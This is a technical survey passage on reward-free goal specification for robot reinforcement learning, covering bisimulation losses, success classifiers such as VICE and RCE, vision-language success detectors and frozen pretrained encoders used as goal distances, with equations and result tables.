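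Comparing actions is another way to do without a task reward. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) builds a bisimulation metric from what the agent can control. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) replaces $|r_i-r_j|$ in the goal-conditioned loss with the difference between the recorded actions. Walking north through two different mazes then counts as similar, and skills learned in one maze can work in others. But Abbasfar and colleagues note that the resulting pair encoder doesn't encode how long a task takes, so it can't measure progress by itself.

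### Five methods in 370 configurations

Luo and colleagues tested whether bisimulation losses are responsible for the benefits that earlier papers attributed to them. Their 2025 study compared five such methods with two baselines across 370 combinations of task and noise. Besides the agents' scores, it measured a "denoising factor":

$$\mathrm{DF}=\frac{D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{different}}+D_{\text{same}}}.$$

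$D_{\text{same}}$ is the average latent distance between observations of the same task state with different noise, and $D_{\text{different}}$ is the average latent distance between randomly chosen observations. If $D_{\text{same}}$ is 1 and $D_{\text{different}}$ is 3, the factor is 0.5. If the noise has no effect on the encoder's output, the factor is 1.

One baseline, SAC, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no extra encoder loss. The other, DeepMDP, adds reward prediction and self-prediction. Self-prediction trains the encoder to make the next latent predictable from the current latent and action. Scores in the table are out of 1,000 and averaged over six tasks in which agents received numbers such as joint angles instead of images. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in each latent to a common mean and spread.

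| Method | Bisimulation-type loss | Self-prediction | Score | Score with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with limited latents | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

DeepMDP with layer normalisation matched SimSR, the best of the bisimulation methods. SimSR already fixes the length of its latents, and it did much worse without its self-prediction loss. DBC has the same two extra losses as DeepMDP plus a metric loss, yet it scored far lower. Limiting the latents' length more than doubled DBC's score, which supports the diagnosis by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong.

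Scores alone can't isolate the effect of the metric loss, because each encoder also learns from the policy's training. Luo and colleagues therefore trained separate encoders that didn't influence the agent collecting the data. Encoders trained only with a metric loss removed some noise, but less than encoders trained only with self-prediction. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement. On this evidence, much of the robustness that people credited to bisimulation probably came from self-prediction and normalisation.

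Defenders of bisimulation metrics can reply that the study tested approximations of the metric. The exact metric removes the distractor completely, whereas all five methods learn from old data and most rely on imperfect models. RAP also had the highest scores on most image-based tasks. The study used mostly locomotion tasks and a single underlying reinforcement learning algorithm.

The choice of noise is a better defence. The noise in the separate encoders' inputs changed at random at every step. No model can predict such noise, so self-prediction training encourages an encoder to drop it. The training doesn't encourage the encoder to drop an unchanging wall, one of the slow features described earlier, so the finding may not carry over to a goal photograph taken in front of a different wall. The study also used no goal images, so it doesn't show which loss makes distance to a goal track progress.

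### Adding bisimulation to latent world models

*Bisimulation metric for Model Predictive Control* (Shimizu and Tomizuka, 2024) adds a bisimulation loss to TD-MPC, a planner that learns from rewards. The modified planner did better than TD-MPC on all five image-based tasks with video distractions.

JEPA-Bisim, by Toso and colleagues, plans towards goal images without any reward. Its extra encoder reduces each patch of DINO-WM's latent from 384 numbers to 32, and the planning cost is the squared Euclidean distance between the new latents. If $w$ is a new latent and $T$ the world model, the added loss is

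$$\big(\lVert w-w'\rVert_2-\gamma\lVert T(w,a)-T(w',a')\rVert_2\big)^2 .$$

This is the usual loss without the reward term, the only term that makes the distance between states nonzero. Suppose the largest distance between any two states is $D$. Each distance must equal $\gamma$ times a distance between next states, so $D \le \gamma D$. Since $\gamma < 1$, this means $D = 0$, so the exact reward-free metric is zero between all states.

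Toso and colleagues prevent this collapse with a variance term, which penalises latents that are too similar across a batch. The term exempts the direction in which the latents vary most, which mainly reflects the background. After 50 passes through the data with an ordinary variance term, the latents for images of the same maze state were still far apart when the backgrounds differed. They moved closer together after the researchers added the exemption and trained for another 40 passes. The exemption may account for much of the model's robustness, although the longer training could also have helped.

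On Push-T, JEPA-Bisim was more robust than DINO-WM but solved fewer attempts with the original background (36%, which is 12 percentage points lower). It solved about 30% with the moving dots that had caused most of DINO-WM's attempts to fail, and 32% after a large colour change, compared with 14% for DINO-WM.

In the maze, planning 25 steps ahead instead of five raised average success across the original background and two altered ones from 78% to 92%. The choice of frozen encoder also mattered. With SimDINOv2, changing the background made little difference, but the planner reached only 40% of its goals even in the original maze. When the researchers trained the whole encoder from scratch, the planner reached 68% of its goals in the original maze and lost an average of 29% of that success under the five visual changes.

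## Success classifiers trained on example outcomes

Bisimulation metrics need a reward, which a user who has only pictures can't supply directly. A success classifier, a network trained on example images to detect whether a task is done, can provide one. The user supplies many images of successful outcomes instead of a single goal image, and the robot gets a reward for reaching situations that the classifier labels as successful.

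### What many examples add

Suppose 50 photographs show a block in a box, and a lamp is on in half of them. A classifier trained on all 50 can learn to ignore the lamp, whereas using a single photograph as a goal image would make the lamp's state part of the goal.

To see why, let $b$ be the block's position and $l$ the state of the lamp. A classifier trained on equal numbers of successes and failures does best if its output is

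$$D(b,l)=\frac{p_{\text{success}}(b,l)}{p_{\text{success}}(b,l)+p_{\text{failure}}(b,l)} .$$

If the lamp is on equally often in both sets at every block position, the probability of the lamp's state appears in every term and cancels, so the classifier's output depends only on the block. But if all the successes show daylight and all the failures show lamplight, the classifier could separate the two sets perfectly by brightness alone. The failures therefore need the same irrelevant variation as the successes.

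A classifier can also accept a set of outcomes. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh, Yang and colleagues trained a robot to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf, using examples that showed the book in different slots. The robot usually chose the slot nearest to where it started. They point out that a goal image would have tied the robot to one slot, although they didn't run that comparison.

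Some goal sets contain situations that no example shows. In a simulated task from *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021), a robot had to reach an object whose size changed with every attempt. It learned to do this even though it couldn't reproduce any of the example images exactly.

When the state is a list of variables instead of an image, the user can define the set directly. Vélez García and colleagues attach a query $q$ to each goal, with $q_i=1$ for variables that matter and $q_i=0$ for the rest. The error is then

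$$d_q(s,g)=\frac{\sum_i q_i\,(s_i-g_i)^2}{\sum_i q_i},$$

and every state with a small enough error counts as a success. Training pairs recorded states with many different queries, so one policy can later pursue a cube position, a cube angle or a gripper position without retraining. The 55.0% success rate in manipulation mentioned earlier was close to the 60.6% of agents trained only on the variables that defined success. In one successful attempt, a learned distance to the complete goal state stayed near its maximum even as the cube reached its target. With a query for the cube's position, the distance fell as the cube approached.

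With images, the variation among the examples has to convey which features matter.

### From a classifier to a reward

The basic method has three steps. The user collects images of successes and failures, a network learns to output the probability $p(\text{success}\mid x)$ for an image $x$, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with the reward

$$r(x)=\log p(\text{success}\mid x).$$

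The logarithm amplifies small increases in the probability of success far from the goal. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the reward rises from −6.9 to −4.6.

The classifier's probability only helps guide the robot if it rises gradually. Singh and colleagues note that neural networks tend to switch abruptly between classes, which leaves the robot with little more than a success signal. They smooth the output with "mixup", which blends pairs of training images and their labels. For example, a blend of 30% success image and 70% failure image gets the label 0.3. In simulation, mixup greatly improved performance at opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly reduced it on a pushing task.

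If the events at different steps are independent, adding up the logarithms over an attempt gives the log-probability that every step succeeds, but a user often wants success only once. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) therefore derive a second objective, the probability that success occurs at least once.

Suppose one plan has success probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 over three steps, and another has 0.5 at each step. The probability of success at every step is 0.009 for the first plan and 0.125 for the second, so the usual reward favours the second plan, which hovers near the goal. The probability of at least one success is 0.919 for the first plan and 0.875 for the second, so an at-least-once objective favours the first plan, which gets to the goal. In a simulated running task with a hand-written success probability, the robot's closest distance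 to its target averaged 0.97 with the at-least-once objective and 2.01 with the every-step objective.

### How a policy exploits a classifier

A classifier is reliable only for images similar to its training data, and reinforcement learning searches for whatever the classifier scores highly. If a classifier wrongly accepts one image in a thousand, a robot that records 25,000 images will get about 25 false successes by chance. Training then steers the policy back towards those situations because they earn a high reward. The arm might, for instance, learn to hide the object from the camera.

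Fu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a classifier trained beforehand on success states and states from a random policy. They used its output to train a four-legged robot to crawl to a point 3 m away. On average, the robot finished 2.71 m from the point with the every-step objective and 3.93 m away, farther than it had started, with the at-least-once objective.

According to Singh and colleagues, only a set of failures that covers all possible situations would rule out exploitation. Nobody can collect such a set in advance, since it has to include mistakes the policy hasn't made yet.

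### Using visited states as failures

Fu and colleagues' method, VICE (variational inverse control with events), trains a classifier to separate the user's examples of success from states the robot has just visited, which it treats as failures. The policy then trains on the reward from the updated classifier, the robot acts again, and the cycle repeats. If the policy reaches a state that the classifier wrongly classifies as a success, that state soon enters the training data as a failure.

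This labelling is crude, because states in which the robot really succeeds also count as failures. To see what happens to them, let $p_{\text{goal}}(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among the examples and $p_{\text{policy}}(x)$ its probability among the visited states. With equal numbers of each, the classifier's average loss from image $x$ is proportional to

$$-p_{\text{goal}}(x)\log D(x)-p_{\text{policy}}(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big).$$

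Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p_{\text{goal}}/D=p_{\text{policy}}/(1-D)$, and therefore

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{goal}}(x)}{p_{\text{goal}}(x)+p_{\text{policy}}(x)} .$$

An exploited state never appears among the examples, so its $p_{\text{goal}}$ is about 0 and the classifier's output drops to about 0 once the policy visits it. For a real success, the output falls only partway. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the visited images are successes, distributed like the examples. Then $p_{\text{policy}}=f\,p_{\text{goal}}$ for those images, and the output is $1/(1+f)$, which is 0.83 when a fifth of the visited images are successes. When all of them are, the visited images have the same distribution as the examples, so the output is 0.5 everywhere.

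An output of 0.5 at the end of training is therefore a good sign, but it makes the classifier unsuitable as a success detector. VICE gets around this by building the policy's action probability into the classifier:

$$D(x,a)=\frac{e^{f(x,a)}}{e^{f(x,a)}+\pi(a\mid x)},$$

where $f$ is now a learned function. The reward comes from $f$, which in theory converges to the log-probability of success, so it can still differ between situations when $D$ is 0.5.

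The formula for $D^*$ also shows that this training favours matching the examples' proportions over just reaching the goal set. If half the examples show a book in the left slot and half in the right, and the policy always puts the book in the left slot, the classifier outputs 0.33 for the left slot and 1 for the right. The policy would therefore get more reward for using the right slot, even if the user has no preference.

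The table compares final distances to the goal for the every-step objective. The maze and the pushing task used images. The last column gives the distances for agents that received a true success signal.

| Task | Success examples | Classifier trained beforehand | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
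| Pushing | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The maze result varied too much over five runs to show a clear benefit. In the pushing task, the differences were many times larger than the variation between runs, and VICE did better than training on the true success signal. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's graded output, which gives partial credit before the robot first succeeds.

### Asking a person about the most convincing images

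VICE needed thousands of example images and millions of steps, which is impractical on a real robot. Singh and colleagues made it more efficient by letting it learn from old experience, and they added occasional questions to the user. The combined method is VICE-RAQ, where RAQ stands for "reinforcement learning with active queries".

At fixed intervals, the system picks the image with the highest success score since the last question and asks the user whether it shows a success. This worked better than asking about the most uncertain image, as active learning methods often do. The policy seeks high scores, so the only classifier errors it can exploit are false successes, which are among the highest-scoring images. If the user says yes, the image joins the examples; otherwise nothing changes, since VICE already treats every visited state as a failure.

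Each of three tasks on a real arm started with 80 success images. The success rates come from ten trials of each method.

| Task | Questions | Robot time | VICE-RAQ | Questions only | VICE only | Classifier trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
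| Putting a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The user labelled at most 0.4% of the robot's steps. A method with a true success rate as low as about 70% could plausibly succeed in ten out of ten trials, but the difference from the classifier trained beforehand is too large to be chance. Simulated tests with five runs per method support the result. Results varied widely between runs when VICE or questions were used alone, but VICE-RAQ was consistent by the end of training.

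In the draping task, the researchers also tried a reward based on the distance between the robot's hand and its final position. The hand moved there in a straight line, and the cloth didn't end up over the box. Distance to a goal image leads to the same failure when it mostly reflects the arm.

A classifier reward can be combined with a learned encoder. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses VICE for the reward and a variational autoencoder to turn images into latents for the policy and the value function. Such a system has a compact input but doesn't use latent distance as the reward.

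### Predicting future success directly

Eysenbach and colleagues do without a separate reward. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a classifier $C(s,a)$ to predict whether the policy will reach a success at some point in the future. The odds, $C/(1-C)$, take the place of a value function and satisfy

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)}=(1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success}\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right].$$

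The right-hand side adds the chance that the task is already done to the discounted odds at the next step.

In training, the user's examples have the label 1. All other recorded steps have labels computed from the classifier's output at the next step. If that output corresponds to odds of $w$, the label is $\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an output of 0.5, the odds are 1 and the label is about 0.47. Because each label depends on the next step's output, high labels spread backwards from the examples along recorded routes.

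In a deterministic world, each additional step the policy takes to reach the nearest success on its route multiplies the odds by $\gamma$. Unlike the output of an ordinary success classifier, RCE's output therefore measures progress in steps and can account for detours. With a single example, the problem becomes the goal-conditioned one from the start of this report.

The tests used 200 success examples per task. RCE beat VICE and several other methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks in which agents received positions and joint angles. It learned to pick objects from a bin and to hammer in a nail, two tasks on which no other method made progress. When given images instead, it learned two reaching tasks and was the only method to make progress at clearing an object off a table. Like the other methods, it struggled with image versions of the harder tasks. Its probabilities were poorly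 calibrated, so an output of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of success.

Eysenbach and colleagues also identify an ambiguity that affects every method trained only on successes. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{success}\mid s)=\frac{p(s\mid\text{success})}{p(s)}\,p(\text{success}),$$

where $p(s)$ is how often the user visited state $s$, which the examples don't reveal. If most of a person's examples show items on an eye-level shelf, that shelf may be better, or simply more convenient for the person. A robot that mostly handles low shelves would assume it is better and might attempt something much harder than necessary. One remedy is to assume the worst case for $p(s)$, which favours policies that reach many of the examples instead of only the easiest ones.

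### Classifiers in SERL and HIL-SERL

Two software systems from 2024 made classifier rewards part of a practical method for training real robots. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lets users choose a hand-written reward, an ordinary classifier or VICE. Training on each task started with 20 demonstrations. With ordinary classifiers as the reward, the robot took 31 minutes to learn to route a cable and 105 minutes to learn to move an object between two bins and back. It succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. It also succeeded in all 100 trials of inserting a part into a circuit board, but that task used a hand-written reward.

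*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents the successor, HIL-SERL. For each task, a person steers the robot through roughly ten attempts, collecting about 200 success images and 1,000 failure images in around five minutes. The classifier trained on these images is usually over 95% accurate on test images. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier accepts an image as a success and 0 otherwise.

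HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task, including installing computer memory, assembling shelves and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Policies trained only to imitate people, with a comparable amount of human data, averaged 49.7% success.

These results show that a simple classifier can be good enough, but not that it would be enough on its own. HIL-SERL also used 20 to 30 demonstrations for each task, and a person corrected the robot during training on most tasks. This help makes up for the lack of partial credit and keeps the policy close to sensible behaviour, where the classifier is most reliable.

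A classifier with 95% accuracy can also give mostly false rewards when successes are rare. Suppose it correctly labels 95% of successes and 95% of failures, and an untrained robot records 10,000 images, of which 100 show a success. The classifier accepts 95 successes and 495 failures, so 84% of the rewards are false. Luo, Xu and colleagues collect extra images of wrongly accepted failures when false rewards become a problem.

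### Vision-language models as success detectors

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, may make it unnecessary to train a new classifier for every task. Given the instruction and a recording of the attempt, such a model can judge whether the robot succeeded. Researchers already use these judgements as rewards, and also to select training data and rank policies.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a detector gets right, so guessing scores 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. Detectors did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where the outcome can depend on whether a part is fully seated, no model exceeded 60%.

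On this varied data, all five models trained to detect robot failures scored below the general models they came from, although for two of them the gap was under half a point. RoboReward-8B, for example, scored 62%, compared with 67.5% for its base model. One detector's published accuracy of 80.6% came from test data in which 80% of the attempts were failures. On balanced data, the detector labelled 28 of 30 successes as failures.

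When a classifier provides the reward, its most important error is classifying a failure as a success, and balanced accuracy may not show how often this happens. *Guardian* (2025) reports both kinds of error for its own detector, which recognised 91% of successful attempts but only 76% of failed ones, so it would reward 24% of failures. The paper's "9% false-positive rate" refers to successes that the detector flagged as failures. On 30 failed kitchen tasks in FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash classified 18 as successes in the main comparison and 13 in a later test.

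Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma 4, another strong model, and found that it often flagged a doubtful detail and then assumed success. In one case, it reported an apple in a bowl that was empty. Longer reasoning didn't fix this, since wrong answers had longer reasoning than right ones. Cropping the image to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score by 2.3 points and its score on one set of simulated tasks by almost 11. Small objects are thus a problem for these detectors as well as for latent distances.

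Newer models score higher on familiar kinds of scenes. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a detector on 52,598 recorded attempts and compared it with general models in October 2026. The table gives balanced accuracy on a robot type in the detector's training data, and on labs and robots outside it.

| Detector | Main-camera images | Familiar robot | Unfamiliar labs and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% |
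| Its base model | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The general models received fewer images than RoboJev, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The comparison with the base model is fair, and it shows that the extra training helped with the familiar robot but not elsewhere. On unfamiliar scenes, RoboJev's probabilities were often too low, so a fixed threshold would reject some real successes.

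The last image often isn't enough to judge an attempt. When RoboJev received only final images from the unfamiliar labs, the chance that it scored a random success above a random failure fell from 89% to 78%. Even a person with the whole video couldn't always decide, and Chen left out 65 of a separate set of 200 public recordings because the outcome was unclear.

RoboJev takes about a quarter of a second per attempt, which is fast enough to provide a reward after each one. Chen hasn't yet trained a policy with it and warns that a policy could exploit the detector's errors. These benchmarks all use recordings made without the detector's influence. Training a policy on a detector's output would push the policy toward behavior that the detector misjudges, so the detector's error rate could be much higher during training.

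False successes are common even without such pressure. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), 500 simulated episodes of each of two tasks were flagged as successes, but the robot had failed in 47.6% of the transfer episodes and 31.8% of the insertion episodes. The paper calls image-based success classifiers the natural tool for catching these failures.

### Choosing between a classifier and a goal image

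None of these studies compared a success classifier with latent distance to a goal image on the same task, so the choice depends on what each method needs.

A goal image requires one photograph, while VICE-RAQ needed 80 images and up to 75 answers, and HIL-SERL needed about 1,200 images. Five minutes of collection is easy to justify for a task that a robot will perform thousands of times, but much harder for a task that comes up once, especially if someone has to steer the robot through it to collect the images.

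The bigger drawback is that a classifier usually serves only one task. Singh and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their method learns nothing that carries over to the next task. An encoder with a distance formula can score any goal image immediately. RIG and LEXA rely on this when they practise on thousands of goals, because no user could provide examples for each one. Vision-language detectors don't need a new classifier for each task, but in unfamiliar settings they are currently much less accurate than HIL-SERL's classifiers are on their training tasks.

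The two methods also tend to fail differently far from the goal. A classifier may give nearly the same low score to every unfinished state, which leaves the robot to explore by chance or learn from demonstrations. A latent distance always provides some direction, but it can be wrong and lead the robot to a dead end. RCE, which predicts future success, could in principle avoid both problems, but its results with images are limited to simple tasks.

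A distance formula also stays the same throughout training if the encoder is frozen, whereas VICE's reward changes every time the classifier does. Luo, Hu and colleagues compare this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The variation between VICE's runs in simulation suggests that the changing reward can make training unreliable. The user's answers in VICE-RAQ reduced this problem.

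If a planner scored plans with a classifier, it would favour plans whose prediction errors improve their score, as it does with latent distance. VICE's remedy doesn't transfer directly, because the robot's record of visited states doesn't include predicted outcomes that it never reaches.

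## Frozen pretrained encoders as ready-made goal distances

A success classifier has to learn each new task from examples, but a frozen encoder might work without any training data from the robot or the user. If the encoder has already learned from internet photographs or videos of people what an open microwave looks like, the distance between its latents for the current image and the goal image might measure how close a robot is to opening the microwave.

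DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC partly rely on this idea. They learn a predictor from recorded actions but use the pretrained encoder, and therefore its distance, without further training.

### What training brings close together

An encoder's training determines which images end up with similar latents.

| Encoder | Training material | What the training brings close together |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Photographs | Different crops of the same photograph |
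| CLIP, SigLIP | Photographs with captions | A photograph and its caption |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly video | Predicted and actual features of hidden parts of a video |
| R3M | Videos of people, with descriptions | Frames close together in time |
| VIP | Videos of people | Frames separated by few steps |
| LIV | Kitchen videos, with descriptions | The same as VIP, plus a video's last frame and its description |

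DINOv2 learns by self-distillation, in which a student network receives one crop of a photograph and learns to match a teacher network's output for another crop. The teacher is a slowly changing copy of the student. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) reports that DINOv2 was trained on about 142 million images and CLIP on 400 million.

CLIP's image and text encoders share one latent space. Training makes each photograph's cosine similarity to its own caption higher than to the other captions in the batch. SigLIP trains on the same kind of data but, as *Exploring The Visual Feature Space for Multimodal Neural Decoding* (2025) describes, uses a sigmoid loss, which classifies each image-caption pair separately as matching or not. Neither loss compares the stages of a task. A photograph of a half-open drawer only has to match its own caption better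 than captions of unrelated scenes, such as dogs or beaches.

The three encoders trained on videos of people include time in their losses. To train R3M, Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, take three frames in order, $i$, $j$ and $k$, along with a frame from another video, whose latent is $z'$. They minimise

$$-\log\frac{e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert}+e^{-\lVert z_i-z_k\rVert}+e^{-\lVert z_i-z'\rVert}},$$

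together with a language loss and a penalty that keeps the latents compact. This puts $j$ closer to $i$ than $k$ is, but it doesn't specify how much closer. The researchers built R3M to supply the input to a policy and didn't test it as a reward.

VIP's loss sets the size of the distances as well as their order. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, treat the last frame of a clip as the goal. If $d(o)$ is the Euclidean distance from frame $o$ to that goal in latent space, the loss is

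$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[d(o_{\text{first}})\big]+\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\,1+\gamma d(o')-d(o)}\big],$$

where $o'$ is the frame after $o$. The second term pushes $d(o)$ up towards $1+\gamma d(o')$, so each frame should be about one step further from the goal than the next frame. The first term keeps the distances from growing beyond that. In the ideal case, a frame $n$ steps from the goal has distance $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$, which is a discounted step count. With VIP's setting of $\gamma=0.98$, this gives 1 at one step, 9.1 at ten and 31.8 at fifty.

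The loss doesn't require action labels, so VIP could learn from about 72,000 clips of people doing everyday tasks. But the method assumes that the people move fairly directly towards the last frame of each clip.

*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) combines VIP's loss with CLIP's, so its goal can be an image or a sentence. *LIV* also proves that the version of VIP's loss for language goals becomes CLIP's loss if every video is its last frame repeated. CLIP's training is therefore like VIP's without the intermediate frames, which helps explain why CLIP's distances may not track progress toward a goal.

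### Scoring an image against a goal

With a goal image, the simplest score is the distance between the state's latent $z_t$ and the goal's latent $z_g$. VIP's reward at each step is the decrease in this distance, $\lVert z_t-z_g\rVert-\lVert z_{t+1}-z_g\rVert$. Over a rollout, these rewards add up to the initial distance minus the final one, so a planner that maximises their sum ranks candidate rollouts only by their last state.

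A user may have a photograph of someone else's open microwave but none of the robot's own. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, therefore compare changes instead of images. The user supplies a "before" picture $G_0$ and an "after" picture $G_f$, and the score for the current image $X_t$ is

$$\cos\big(\psi(X_t)-\psi(X_0),\;\psi(G_f)-\psi(G_0)\big),$$

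where $\psi$ is the encoder and $X_0$ the robot's first image. The subtraction removes any constant difference between the two kitchens.

Suppose the first latent coordinate mostly reflects how far the microwave door is open, and the second mostly reflects the kitchen. The user's pictures have latents $(2,5)$ with the door closed and $(4,5)$ with it open. The robot starts at $(1,1)$ and reaches $(2,1)$ by opening the door halfway. Although this is progress, the plain cosine similarity between the robot's latent and that of the open-door picture falls from 0.99 to 0.91. The robot's change, $(1,0)$, points in the same direction as the change between the user's pictures, $(2,0)$, so the similarity between the changes is 1. It would also be 1 with the door fully open, because cosine similarity ignores length. This score can therefore detect the right kind of change but doesn't measure how much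 of it is complete.

With an encoder like CLIP, the goal can be a sentence, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the latents of the camera image and the sentence. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues tested this reward in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*.

### Projecting out what the goal doesn't mention

Most of what an image of a kneeling robot contains, such as the floor and the lighting, has nothing to do with kneeling. Rocamonde and colleagues add a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". Let $s$, $g$ and $b$ be the latents of the image, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, all scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $b$ and $g$. Their reward is

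$$R=1-\tfrac12\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s)+(1-\alpha)\,s-g\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L(s)$ is the point on the line closest to $s$. With $\alpha=0$, the reward is the plain cosine similarity, because $\lVert s-g\rVert^2=2-2\cos(s,g)$ for vectors of length 1. With $\alpha=1$, only the position along the line counts.

This two-dimensional example exaggerates the effect. Let $b=(-0.6,0.8)$ and $g=(0.6,0.8)$, so the line through them is horizontal and kneeling corresponds to moving right. Image A shows a kneeling robot in an unusual scene, with latent $(0.6,-0.8)$. Image B shows a half-kneeling robot in an ordinary scene, with latent $(0,1)$. Projection moves A to the goal, $(0.6,0.8)$, and B to $(0,0.8)$.

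| $\alpha$ | Reward for A, kneeling | Reward for B, half kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.28 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Projection corrects the ranking here because the vertical direction is irrelevant. If that direction instead encoded whether the robot had fallen, full projection would give a fallen robot a perfect score. Rocamonde and colleagues can't be sure that two sentences capture everything that matters, so they tune $\alpha$. Most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

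### Finding finished tasks in old recordings

Cui and colleagues first tested frozen encoders without training a robot. They recorded a simulated arm attempting kitchen tasks, adding random noise to its actions so that some attempts failed. They then used an encoder to score every frame against a goal and checked what share of the 25 highest-scoring frames showed the task completed. The table shows this share averaged over six tasks. ResNet50 is a network trained to classify photographs, and MoCo is trained to match altered versions of the same photograph.

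| Goal given as | ResNet50 | MoCo | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the same scene | 77.7% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| Images from the internet | 29.9% | 43.3% | 60.7% |
| Drawings | 24.8% | 29.3% | 41.9% |
| A sentence | – | – | 9.8% |

Picking frames at random would score 11.4%, so the sentences did not help on average, although the one for opening the right-hand door scored 46%. Scores for images also varied widely between tasks. With internet images, MoCo scored 1% on the sliding door, even though a third of all frames would have counted as correct.

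On real hand-held footage of people opening things, CLIP lost its lead and did only slightly better than chance, while ResNet50 and MoCo did substantially better.

The similarity scores improved a policy learned from recordings. Plain imitation reached 80.7% of an expert's return, while a related method that also used the scores reached 90.8% with internet images as goals. However, the goal images were selected for their high similarity, and a policy learned from fixed recordings has little chance to find images that fool the encoder.

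### Giving the search more candidates

Ma and colleagues tested the distance more stringently by having a planner search for any actions that lowered it. They used 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each filmed from three angles, with goal images taken from the ends of demonstrations. The planner ran its candidate actions in the simulator, so prediction errors couldn't cause failures.

With 32 candidates per step, a search using VIP's distance solved about 30% of the tasks, and more candidates raised this to 44%. Most of the other encoders, including R3M and ResNet50, often did worse as the search got stronger. Several increased the error in the robot's own pose on average.

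Since the simulator was exact, lower success must mean that some states with a lower latent distance were further from the real goal. Similarly, the agents in *FOUNDER* ran on the spot while their cosine reward rose. A weak search can hide such errors because it never reaches the misleading states. One exception among the rivals, an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images from the same videos as VIP, improved with more search but remained far behind VIP.

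Ma and colleagues also measured how often the distance to the last frame rose during recordings of a real robot. The table lists this alongside each encoder's average success in a separate simulated test, where the encoder only supplied the input to a policy that imitated demonstrations.

| Encoder | Steps on which the distance rose | Success as input to an imitation policy |
|---|---|---|
| VIP | 24% | 53.6% |
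| R3M | 32% | 55.9% |
| ResNet50 | 37% | 41.8% |
| MoCo | 38% | 45.0% |
| CLIP | 44% | 44.3% |

R3M was slightly better than VIP as an input and clearly worse as a distance.

The real-robot test compared two policies trained on the same demonstrations with the same encoder. One imitated every step equally, while the other gave high-reward steps more weight, in proportion to $e^{\tau R}$, where the reward $R$ is the fall in latent distance. Each policy had ten trials per task.

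| Task | VIP, plain | VIP, weighted | R3M, plain | R3M, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Both versions use the same encoder, so the gain from weighting comes from the distance. The gains with VIP are large even for ten trials. But the policy still learned from about 20 demonstrations per task, and the goal latent was an average over their last frames, so these results don't show that a robot can work from one photograph without task data.

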